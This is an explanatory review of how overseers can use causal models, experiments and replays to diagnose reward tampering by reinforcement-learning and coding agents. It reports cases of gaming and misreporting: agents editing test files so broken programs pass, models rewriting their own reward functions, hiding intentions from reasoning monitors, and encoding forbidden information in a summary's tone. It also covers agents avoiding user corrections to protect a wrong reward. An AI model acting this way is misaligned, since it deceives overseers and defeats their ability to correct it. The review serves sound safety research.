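# Identifying tampering incentives from the data an agent's overseers can collect

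## Tampering, causal models and the data overseers have

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that bring it a high reward, a number based on what happens after it acts. The designers usually have an *intended reward* in mind, the score they would give if they could judge the outcome directly, but generally nobody records it. The agent instead receives the output of the *reward process*, which consists of the sensors, code, stored settings and human feedback that turn events into a number. An agent *tampers* when it influences the reward process in a way the designers did not intend. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering from gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly written reward rule without influencing the reward process.

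A *proxy* is a measured quantity that designers reward or monitor in place of the thing they care about. A proxy breaks down when it stops tracking that goal once an agent optimises it. Tampering is one way this can happen. An agent's *overseers*, the people and tools that train, test and monitor it, have to diagnose such failures from whatever records they can obtain.

Suppose a coding agent is working on a program with a bug. A test file is in the same folder, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when every test passes and 0 otherwise. It can fix the program, or it can alter the test file so that the broken program passes. The logs show repeated passes. Does the agent gain reward by altering the test file?

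*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark by Jonathan Gabor and colleagues, gives an agent a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs them, and lets it edit all three. The benchmark holds back 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) ran eight models on nine EvilGenie problems with defective tests, most of which rejected some valid answers. Gomez compared file hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file does, before and after each of 1,440 runs. In 95 runs, the agent had altered the test script or the test cases. The submitted program was still correct in 70 of these runs. In ten, it was wrong but passed the altered tests. In the other 15, either the program was wrong and still failed, or Gomez could not classify the run.

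### Four questions about one test file

Those 95 edits are relevant to four questions that people often confuse: whether tampering occurred, whether the setup rewards it, whether this trained agent pursues it, and whether the agent would pursue it in a new setting.

A file hash provides most of the evidence needed to decide whether tampering occurred, but the designers must also specify what they assumed the agent would leave alone. Everitt and colleagues define tampering relative to conditions the designers assumed would hold, such as the agent not changing the reward code, and note that a standard description of states, actions and rewards does not contain those conditions. Changing a test file is tampering if the agent's job was to fix the program, but ordinary work if its job was to update the tests. A hash of the test file also misses gaming that leaves the file unchanged, such as writing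 code that fits only the visible tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen Team, lists such code separately from changes to tests and expected outputs.

Whether the setup rewards tampering depends on the environment and the reward process, not on the agent. *FrogNano* (2026), an account of training a small coding agent, includes a detector for submissions that change only test files and describes such submissions as usually ineffective. So an agent can tamper even where tampering isn't rewarded. An agent can also leave the tests alone where tampering could be rewarded. In Gomez's setup, editing the tests could be rewarded even when the program was correct, because the original tests might have rejected it, but four of the eight models never changed the test files, although they could have.

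To find out whether a trained agent *pursues* tampering, overseers need to know what its edits respond to. An agent may change a test because a pass brings reward, or because it thinks the test is wrong. Gomez had a second model search the agents' reasoning and code comments for complaints about the tests, and it found them in 68 of 103 runs in which an agent had edited the test files and still submitted a correct program. These complaints are consistent with an agent repairing a test it thought was broken, but they are equally consistent with an agent that noticed the defect and cared only about the pass.

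Tampering may also appear in new settings where nobody has looked for it. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable environments. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in an environment they had not trained on. The rate was below one per cent, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour. The review cautions that such a training sequence may not arise outside the laboratory.

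### Structural causal models

Researchers state such questions precisely using a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. For the coding agent, let *T* be the task, *A* the agent's action, *P* the program and *F* the test file it leaves behind, and *R* the reward.

- *A* = *f*(*T*, noise)
- *P* = *g*(*T*, *A*, noise)
- *F* = *h*(*T*, *A*)
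- *R* = 1 if *P* passes the tests in *F*, and 0 otherwise

The noise stands for whatever the causal model leaves out, such as the random draws a language model uses to pick its next word. Under the definition in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), a complete model also specifies how probable each value of the noise is.

The *do-operation* replaces one equation and keeps the others. Here, do(*F* = original) replaces the third equation with *F* = original, so the test file is the original one whatever the agent did. Overseers can do this by restoring the file after the agent finishes and before they score the program. Locking the file at the start is a different intervention. It also changes the equation for *A*, because an agent that finds it cannot edit the tests may spend its time on something else.

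With a model in hand, three kinds of quantity come apart.

- *Observational* quantities describe what overseers see when they change nothing: among logged runs with an altered test file, the share that passed.
- *Interventional* quantities describe what happens when they set something: the share of runs that would pass if they locked the test file in every run.
- *Counterfactual* quantities describe what would have happened to the same case under a different setting: whether this run, in which the agent altered the file and passed, would have passed with the file locked.

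An action can be associated with worse outcomes in observed data even when taking it would improve them. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where the physician gives one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else. When their model's one free parameter is 0.1, nobody on the first treatment recovers, compared with 37.5% on the second. Yet 40% would recover if the clinic gave everybody the first treatment, and only 30% if it gave everybody the second. The results reverse because age affects both which treatment patients get and whether they recover. Task difficulty can cause the same reversal for the coding agent. If the agent alters tests only on the hardest tasks, and some of its alterations fail, altered runs may have a lower pass rate in the logs than the rest, even though altering the file raises the chance of a pass on each of those tasks.

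Computing a counterfactual takes more than the do-operation. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure, which is to infer the noise in this case from the record, replace the equation in question, and then compute the outcome using the inferred noise. Inferring the noise makes the answer specific to this run rather than about runs in general, and this step requires the equations themselves.

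### Identified and bounded quantities

A quantity is *identified* if the available data and the stated assumptions together determine its value. It is *bounded*, or partially identified, if they only narrow its value to a range.

Suppose overseers randomly assign runs to two groups, and 60% pass with the test file open to editing while 50% pass with it locked. These data identify the lock's average effect, which is to lower the pass rate by ten percentage points. The share of tasks that the agent passes with the file open but would fail with it locked could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Out of 100 tasks, perhaps 50 pass either way, 10 pass only with the file open and 40 never pass. Or perhaps 10 pass either way, 50 pass only with the file open and 40 pass only with it locked. Both patterns produce the observed pass rates, so these data cannot narrow the range.

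The second pattern could plausibly occur, because a lock might lead the agent to repair programs that it would otherwise have left broken. If overseers assume that a lock never turns a failure into a pass, they get an answer of exactly 10%. The answer is exact only because of that assumption, and overseers cannot tell from the two pass rates whether the assumption is true.

More runs would shrink the margin of error but would not narrow the range from 10% to 50%. With 100 runs in each group, the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points either way; with 10,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 1.4. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes the same distinction between statistical theory, which deals with what a sample shows about a population, and the study of identification, which deals with the difficulties that remain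 when the sample grows without limit. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) uses the term "ignorance region" for this sort of range, to distinguish it from a confidence interval, which shrinks as the sample grows.

Gomez's experiment has the other kind of limit, which testing more problems would fix. It has 360 runs per condition but only nine problems, and runs on the same problem are so similar that Gomez estimates the 360 carry about as much information as 27 independent runs.

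A range can still be useful. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) argues against treating identification as all or nothing. The widest range uses the data alone and already excludes some values. Each further assumption narrows it, and readers can see what they must assume to get the narrower range. In the example, the overseers know that the open file makes the difference on at least one task in ten.

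### What overseers can collect

Logs are the easiest data to collect, since the agent's work produces them anyway, but they contain only what someone chose to record. Gomez's first detector, a language model that read the submitted program, could not have noticed an altered test file because it was not given the agent's commands. The hash comparison caught every alteration but did not show why the agent made it. The final answer disclosed the edit in only three of the 95 runs. Visible reasoning helps, but Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that when developers build a monitor of that reasoning into the training signal, the resulting models can hide their intentions there and go on hacking. Even a complete log records only one course of events per run.

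Overseers can also change the agent's instructions or its environment, at random or in every combination, and compare the results. This takes many runs in an environment they control. When Gomez added a written policy against hacking and a tool for reporting defects, the share of runs with any form of reward hacking fell from 23.6% to 5.3%. A brief instruction in the prompt alone lowered the share to 16.9%, but runs with altered test files rose from 35 to 44. Such effects are hard to predict. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, which Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80% of runs, and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

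Such comparisons measure the average effect, over runs, of everything the experimenter changed, which may be more than one thing. Gomez notes that the combined condition also used reworded instructions, so part of its effect may come from the wording.

Retraining a model under changed conditions can provide evidence about how a tendency arose. It also takes the most resources, because every comparison requires another training run. The Qwen Team trained a coding model with and without a blocker against hacking. Rogero reproduces a graph from that work and takes it as some evidence that successful cheating during training strengthens the habit. Because retraining creates a different model, it shows what the training procedure tends to produce, but the agent already in use may have turned out differently.

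A *replay* runs the same saved state again, with the same random seed, under a different action or input. It comes closest to a counterfactual. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, assume as a basic constraint on experiments that a unit can go through a given causal mechanism only once. A patient who has taken a drug, for example, cannot go back and not take it. Saved software seems to loosen that constraint. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator that restores one snapshot into two branches, which are bit-for-bit identical up to the single change under study. For the coding agent, the replay that takes the least compute repeats only the scoring. If overseers kept the program and the original tests, and the tests behave the same way every time, they can check whether this run's pass depended on the altered file. It is harder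 to find out what the agent would have written if the file had been locked, because the agent itself has to run again.

That second kind of replay needs more than a transcript. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that a text history cannot restore hidden state, undo irreversible operations or reverse changes in outside services. A fixed seed does not guarantee the same output either. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and batch size can alter the order of the arithmetic and so slightly change the result. The same prompt may therefore get a different answer when the server is busier. Engineers can remove this variation, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 34% in one serving system. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes limiting that overhead to requests that need exact repetition, including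 safety audits.

Many tools estimate interventional quantities rather than counterfactual ones. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats an agent's run as a structural causal model, returns to a chosen step, and lets the agent continue many times with fresh randomness. This gives the distribution of outcomes from that step onwards, but does not preserve the noise of the original run.

Finally, overseers with access to the model's weights can examine its internals. *Breaking Bad* (2026) links reward hacking to activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) associated with a task "going badly". The distinctions above also apply inside the network, where reading activations is observation and altering them is intervention. This work requires access that outside testers often lack, as well as examples that are already correctly labeled. Overseers also still have to interpret an activation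 that accompanies hacking before they can treat it as evidence of the agent's goals.

### Five views

Researchers disagree about how far this material can take a diagnosis of tampering, and their positions fall into five views.

- A causal diagram of the system is enough, because its arrows show where an instrumental control incentive, the formal notion that an optimal agent's decision affects its utility by way of a given variable, can exist.
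- Experiments on the agent are enough, because overseers can change the test file, the reward or the instructions and watch what the agent does.
- No experiment can measure the quantity that some definitions of tampering incentives name, because it compares one case under two actions that cannot both be taken, and a theorem shows that lower kinds of data do not in general settle higher kinds of question.
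- Bounds and rankings are enough, because overseers who must choose between agents or safeguards can often do so without an exact value.
- Behaviour does not reveal the agent's goal, because agents with different goals can act alike in every run that overseers record.

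## The view that a causal diagram of the system is enough

Designers decide what an agent can change and what its reward depends on. For the coding agent, they set the file permissions and write the script that runs the tests, so they know without looking at any logs that the agent can alter the test file and that the reward depends on the file's contents. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey, Marcus Hutter and others have formalized this kind of reasoning. They treat an incentive as a property of the training setup, and designers can often work it out from the setup's structure.

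Analysing the system's structure has an advantage over testing the agent's behaviour, because a more capable agent may find ways of tampering that the tested one missed. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues look for designs under which tampering would not help an agent gain reward, however capable it became. The method also requires fairly little knowledge. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) point out that designers can reach firm conclusions without knowing how strongly one variable affects another. Designers need to know which variables affect which, but this often follows from their own design choices.

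### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph that has three kinds of node and whose arrows never form a loop. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what it maximises, and ordinary nodes for everything else. An arrow into a utility node or an ordinary node means that one variable directly influences another. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when it chooses.

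In the coding agent's diagram, the action *A* is the decision, the reward *R* is the utility, and the task *T*, the program *P* and the test file *F* are ordinary nodes. Following the equations given earlier, *T* has an arrow to *A*, *T* and *A* each have arrows to both *P* and *F*, and *P* and *F* each have an arrow to *R*.

The diagram keeps the arrows of a structural causal model and leaves out the equations. To define incentives exactly, Everitt, Carey and colleagues put the equations back for every node except the decision, and call the result a structural causal influence model. The agent supplies the missing equation when it adopts a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what it knows. An *optimal* policy has the highest expected utility.

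### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X*, given the information *c* it has when it decides, if the following holds for every optimal policy:

E[*U* under do(*X* = *X*(*d*)) | *c*] ≠ E[*U* | *c*]

Here *U* is the total utility, *d* is an alternative decision, and *X*(*d*) is the value *X* would have taken if the agent had chosen *d*. The right side is the expected utility when the agent follows its optimal policy. The left side is the expected utility when the agent follows the same policy but *X*, and only *X*, takes the value it would have had under *d*. If the two sides differ, the agent's decision affects its utility through *X*.

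Suppose the coding agent has two options. It can repair the program and leave the tests alone, which works 70% of the time, or it can leave the program broken and rewrite the tests so that any program passes. Rewriting the tests is the only optimal policy, with an expected reward of 1. Now suppose the agent follows that policy, but we change only the test file, to what it would have been if the agent had chosen to repair the program. The original tests are back, the program is still broken, and the reward is 0. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the test file.

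If repairs always worked, both options would earn a reward of 1. For an agent that repairs the program, swapping in the rewritten tests would make no difference, since a correct program also passes the rewritten tests. The definition requires a difference under every optimal policy, so there is no incentive in this case.

An instrumental control incentive is also not always an incentive to tamper. Suppose that repairs always work, but the agent has a third option of corrupting the test file so that nothing passes. Under any optimal policy, the agent's reward would fall to 0 if the file took this corrupted value. By definition, the agent now has an instrumental control incentive on the file, although it can earn the full reward without touching it. The incentive may only be a reason to leave the file intact. To diagnose tampering, overseers also have to consider which changes to the file would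 raise the reward and whether the designers intended them.

In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition of an instrumental control incentive by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through *X*, and the other influences it in every other way. The agent has this incentive on *X* if the first copy affects its utility.

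In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues equate the incentive with a *natural indirect effect* of the decision on utility through *X*, under every optimal policy. This is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's term for the change in an outcome when the action stays the same but the mediating variable takes the value it would have had under another action. The definition combines two decisions in a single case, and there is a separate dispute about whether any experiment can measure such a quantity.

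### The path criterion

Checking the definition directly would require the equations, but *Agent Incentives* proves a criterion that requires only the diagram. A diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node.

A missing path rules out the incentive. If no path runs from the decision to *X*, then *X* has the same value whatever the agent decides, so giving *X* the value it would have had under *d* changes nothing. If no path runs from *X* to the utility, then changing *X* cannot change the utility. In both cases, the two sides of the definition are equal. This argument works for any policy, so designers can rely on it even when the agent's policy is not optimal.

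*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines two properties that such a criterion can have. It is *sound* if, whenever it rules out an incentive, the incentive is absent from every decision problem with that diagram. It is *complete* if it rules out the incentive whenever the diagram alone is enough to do so. The path criterion has both properties. To prove completeness, Everitt, Carey and colleagues take any diagram with a path through *X* and build an example in which the incentive exists. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and each variable along the path copies the one before it, so the utility equals the choice. The agent does best by choosing 1, and its utility would fall to 0 if *X* took the value it has when the agent chooses 0. Completeness therefore means that no better rule exists for reading the diagram, but an incentive that the diagram allows may still be absent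 from the actual system.

In the coding agent's diagram, the path from *A* through *F* to *R* means the agent may have an incentive to influence the test file. Restoring the original file before scoring removes this path, because the reward no longer depends on the file the agent leaves behind. The designers can work this out before running the agent, provided the diagram isn't missing any arrows, such as one from the agent's action to the scoring script.

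*Response incentives* concern influence in the opposite direction, from the world to the agent's decision. A variable has one if, under every optimal policy, setting it to another value could change what the agent does. The test is again a directed path, from the variable to the decision, after removing arrows that bring the agent no useful information. Designers may want a response incentive on a shutdown button, so that the agent stops when someone presses it. They would not want an instrumental control incentive there, because the agent might then try to influence whether anyone presses it.

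### Rocks and diamonds

The reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues applies this method to a small gridworld, a simulated board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but two adjustable settings, one for diamonds and one for rocks, determine the reward:

reward = (diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

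Each setting is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the board. When the agent steps on a setting's tile, that setting changes sign. Another tile represents the user. If the agent visits it, the user corrects the settings to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the settings wrongly favour rocks. The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the setting tiles.

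A standard agent gains by breaking these assumptions. It changes both settings to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 at every step, whereas the intended settings would give it 0. The diagram shows two paths from the agent's first action to the later rewards, one through the later settings and the other through the positions of the rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to gain reward only through the second path.

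Everitt and colleagues analyse several designs that remove the path through the settings or change what the agent can gain from it.

| Design | Reward function the agent maximises | Incentive that may remain | Behaviour in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whichever is installed at each step | To change it | Sets both settings to +1 and collects both |
| Current reward function, allowing for later changes | The one installed now | To preserve it | Avoids the user and the setting tiles, and collects rocks |
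| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | The one installed now | None | Does not avoid the user or touch the setting tiles, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | The intended one, inferred from the user's data | To make the data more informative | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward | The one that would be installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | To make the installed one more informative about that one | Predicts that the user would reward diamonds, and collects them |

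*Current-reward-function optimisation* goes back to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. At each step *t*, the settings *θ*ₜ give the state *S*ₜ a reward *R*(*S*ₜ; *θ*ₜ). A standard agent maximises the sum of these rewards. An agent of Schmidhuber's type, choosing at step *k*, instead maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; *θ*ₖ), so it judges every future state by the settings in force at step *k*. Changing the settings later will not make a future state look better to it.

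The agent may still care about later settings because they will guide its later actions. If it favours rocks now and foresees that a correction would change what it does later, it has a reason to keep the user from making one. In the diagram, the path runs from its first action through the later settings to its second action, and then to the reward. The design removes the incentive to install a more generous reward function but leaves an incentive to protect a wrong one. In the other version of the design, the agent plans as if the current settings would govern all its future actions. That removes the path, so the agent has no reason to interfere with the user's corrections.

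The choice between these two versions may depend on the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, may naturally ignore later changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related method, may naturally account for them. They also see a use for both versions, because an agent that preserves its reward function protects it from accidents as well as corrections.

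Both versions depend on assumptions, which appear in the diagrams as missing arrows.

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if the agent can change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The reward for a state depends only on that state, and not on the settings in force when the state occurs.
- The settings carry no information about how the world will change. Only the version that allows for later changes needs this assumption. It fails if the agent can change its reward function and learn something useful from how the user reacts.

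*Direct learning* makes the intended reward function itself the target. The agent cannot observe this function, so it treats the user's corrections as evidence about it. If assumptions like those above hold for the user's data, the agent has no reason to corrupt the evidence, though it may have a reason to gather more. Everitt and colleagues note that gathering more could go badly, for example if the agent interrogated the user by force. The designers also have to specify how the user's data relate to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so cannot learn the relationship from its data. If they specify it wrongly, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

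The *counterfactual reward* design avoids that problem by using the reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent can learn to predict this function only if the user updates the settings in a stable way that is the same in the imagined world as in the real one. The design also needs all three assumptions in the list. The agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the fixed policy.

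These designs protect the reward function but not the information that goes into it. In another version of the gridworld, the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's field of view, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view, like taping pictures to a camera lens. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation, because the agent needs to keep track of where the real diamonds are to predict what it will see once the view clears. Even then, the agent may find beliefs that the reward function interprets incorrectly.

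### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise several of these designs in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call part of the world *delicate* if designers would struggle to write a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs may be delicate, and so may the code that computes the reward. A path-specific objective trains the agent on the effects of its actions, excluding effects that pass through the delicate variables. Designers score an action by the utility it would bring if the delicate variables took the values they would have had under some default action. No path then runs from the action through those variables to the objective, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them.

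Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route brings a reward of 1. A short route would bring 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its options as if the person would stay in the way whatever it did, so it sees no value in the short route and takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the same agent will take the short route. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, this sometimes happened, and its average reward rose to 1.43.

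Designers can obtain the default values by simulating a trusted policy, writing a rule for how the delicate variables usually change, or holding those variables at their present values. Counterfactual reward corresponds to the first method. Current-reward-function optimisation corresponds to the third, with the installed reward function as the delicate variable. Simulation requires a model that the designers can run because, as Farquhar and colleagues concede, experiments alone cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step.

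The delicate variables must also be *stable*, meaning that an agent that is not trying to influence them is unlikely to harm them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues point out that earlier designs also relied on this without acknowledging it. They tested the requirement in a simulated recommendation system, where users grow more interested in whatever topics the system shows them. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even a system that recommended topics at random changed users' preferences somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable, though one bad case is enough to show that it is not.

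Penalizing the agent for changing the delicate variable creates a different problem, as Ward, Everitt and colleagues show using the path criterion. If the agent loses reward whenever a user's preferences move away from a baseline, the penalty puts those preferences on a path to its reward. The agent may then try to stop the user from developing new interests.

### Absence, presence and strength

The designs above rely on missing paths. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram can show that an incentive is absent, but never that it is present. An arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, and the actual equation may ignore it. With the same arrows, the coding agent had an incentive on the test file when its repairs worked 70% of the time, but none when they always worked and its only other option was to make the tests easier.

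The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Rewriting the tests raises the expected reward by 0.3 if repairs work 70% of the time, but by only 0.01 if they work 99% of the time. An overseer deciding which of two setups to fix first would want to know this difference. *Agent Incentives* lists comparing incentives among the things its criteria cannot do.

It is not known how often the incentives that a causal diagram allows are actually present. Carey suggests that it may be possible to prove that they nearly always are, by an argument like the one showing that connected variables in a causal graph are almost always statistically dependent. Even with such a proof, overseers would still need to know how strong an incentive is, since one worth a millionth of a reward point would also count as present.

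Later authors sometimes overlook this limit. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the tampering analysis for the claim that an agent has a "formally derived" incentive to modify a human process that stands between it and its goal, but the analysis supports only the weaker claim that a standard agent *may* have one.

When an agent acts many times, its incentive at one step can also depend on what it does at the others. Carey gives the example of a lock that opens only when two digits are both 9. The agent has an incentive to control the second digit only if it sets the first correctly. The diagram can still rule incentives out. Carey proves that if designers treat all the other decisions as ordinary variables and no path runs from the remaining decision through *X* to the utility, that decision carries no instrumental control incentive on *X*, whatever the agent does at the other steps.

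The answer also depends on which part of the system the modeller labels as the agent and on whether the diagram's arrows are right. Overseers would have to establish both independently of the diagram.

### Recent uses of the criterion

The path criterion has helped to justify at least one new training method. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards from later steps, so paths run from each action through later states to later rewards. A MONA agent doesn't count those later rewards when it chooses an action, so it has no incentive to set up a hack that raises them. The overseer's approval still lies on a path from action to reward, so the agent may have an incentive to mislead the overseer.

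In one experiment, which resembles the coding example, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then poor programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

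Another experiment deliberately restored the path. The agent had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. MONA prevented hacking when approval for the summary came from an overseer's judgement. But when approval came from letting a frozen model make the decision and scoring the result, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. The diagram shows why this was possible, since approval now depended on the summary's consequences.

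These results support reasoning from missing paths, at least in small environments built to make hacking possible. But the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning showed only that hacking might earn more reward, and training runs were needed to show that the agents would learn to do it. MONA also leaves some hacks possible. The coding agent could still write a program that just lists the expected answers, because this takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent may still hack after the incentive is removed from training, because it may have picked up the tendency in some other way.

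The criterion is less reassuring about other safety methods. Ward and colleagues consider systems that learn from human feedback. The person sees the agent's behaviour before judging it, so a path runs from the behaviour through the person's preferences to the feedback. A second AI system that helps the person spot mistakes may make manipulation harder, but it does not remove the path. Neither does letting the person inspect the agent's internal workings, which may also give the agent an incentive to disguise its reasoning.

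Researchers have also extended the framework beyond incentives. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) draws on this line of work to develop a general framework for modelling decisions.

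*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes the analysis of causal influence diagrams as descriptive, and contrasts it with measuring whether an incentive changes what an agent does. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) reports such a measurement for instrumental behaviour in language-model agents, meaning steps that would help with almost any goal. This behaviour appeared in 84 of 1,680 runs. When the researchers made such a step useless for the task but still permitted it, the rate fell by 7.6 percentage points. In a diagram, this change would remove the path from the step to the agent's goal. Designers could have predicted from the diagram that the rate might fall, but they needed the runs to learn by how much.

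## The view that experiments on the agent are enough

Overseers can experiment on the agent instead of reasoning from a diagram. They can restore the original test file before scoring and measure how much reward the agent loses. They can also retrain the agent in a setup where editing the file earns nothing, and check whether it still edits. Neither experiment requires knowing the system's equations or what would have happened in a particular run if the agent had acted differently. On this view, overseers can learn what they need to know about tampering from these results and drop the harder quantity in the formal definition.

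### Controlled effects

The definition of an instrumental control incentive gives the test file the value it would have had under another action. A *controlled effect* gives it a value that the overseers choose. If *f*₀ is the original test file, the controlled effect of restoring it is

*C* = E[*R*] − E[*R* under do(*F* = *f*₀)]

Both averages cover runs in which the agent behaves as usual, and only the scoring differs. For the agent that leaves the program broken and rewrites the tests so that anything passes, the first average is 1 and the second is 0, so *C* = 1. For an agent that always repairs the program and leaves the tests alone, *C* = 0.

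Ordinary logs do not supply the second average, because task difficulty may affect both whether the agent edits the file and whether it passes. Randomisation removes this problem. After the agent finishes, the overseers toss a coin and, if it lands heads, restore the original file before scoring. The toss is independent of the task, the program and the noise, so the two groups contain the same mix of all three, apart from chance differences that shrink as runs accumulate. The tails group gives E[*R*], because the overseers changed nothing in those runs. The heads group gives E[*R* under do(*F* = *f*₀)], because every run in it has the original file and is otherwise as the agent left it. Subtracting one average from the other gives *C*. For this reason, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) could call identification trivial once experimental data are available.

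The argument requires that restoring the file change nothing else that affects the score. It also requires that the agent not foresee the restoration, since an agent that expects the original tests back may work differently. If overseers can replay the scoring, they can score each program against both files instead of flipping a coin.

Overseers can fix the action as well, for instance by submitting an edit of their own, and compare two actions *a* and *d* while the file stays at *f*₀:

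E[*R* under do(*A* = *a*, *F* = *f*₀)] − E[*R* under do(*A* = *d*, *F* = *f*₀)]

Let *a* be rewriting the tests and *d* be attempting a repair that works 70% of the time. When the agent is scored with the test file it leaves behind, rewriting earns 0.3 more on average than repairing. When it is scored with the original file, rewriting earns 0.7 less, so the advantage of rewriting comes entirely from changing the file.

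For the test file, the substitution makes little difference. If the agent doesn't tamper with the tests, the file is *f*₀ in every run, so the controlled effect and the natural indirect effect compare the same two averages. But a user's political opinions have no fixed untampered value, because they would have shifted somewhat whatever the agent did. Holding them at last month's value would measure a different effect from the one in the definition.

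A positive *C* also does not establish tampering, because the agent may only have corrected a defective test, as it may have in some of Gomez's runs.

Overseers can measure how much reward an existing agent gets from editing the file by restoring the file at scoring. To learn whether the agent edits *because* edits have been rewarded, they need to stop rewarding edits and train again. If the new agent repairs programs instead, the old reward was sustaining the edits.

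### Agents as systems that adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues use this kind of retraining to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

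To make this testable, the method pairs each variable with a second variable that represents its *mechanism*, the rule by which it depends on its causes. Setting an ordinary variable changes a single episode after the agent has settled on a policy, while setting a mechanism changes the rule in every episode and leaves the agent time to learn about the change.

The paper's smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so choosing right finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If experimenters lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and let the mouse learn, it switches to left because that is now the better choice. It also switches if the ice starts sending it the wrong way more than half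 the time.

These responses show that the mouse is making a decision, but not whether it cares about its position or the cheese. So the experimenters make the mouse equally likely to find cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, which means that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects, so no similar change could show that the cheese is also just a means, and the method labels the cheese as the goal.

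Kenton and colleagues turn these steps into an algorithm that varies one mechanism at a time while holding the rest fixed, and draws the causal influence diagram. They prove the diagram is correct under five assumptions, some of which are demanding. The agents must find the best policy after every change and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. Experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. When a human and a robot share one goal, an assumption fails and the algorithm merges them into a single agent. The labels also depend on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave out the true goal but include its direct causes, the algorithm will label those causes as goals.

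The relevant experiment would train the coding agent under several scoring rules, some using the edited tests and others using the originals. If the agent learns to edit tests only under the rules that reward editing, its edits are an adaptation to reward. If it edits equally often under all the rules, something else causes the edits.

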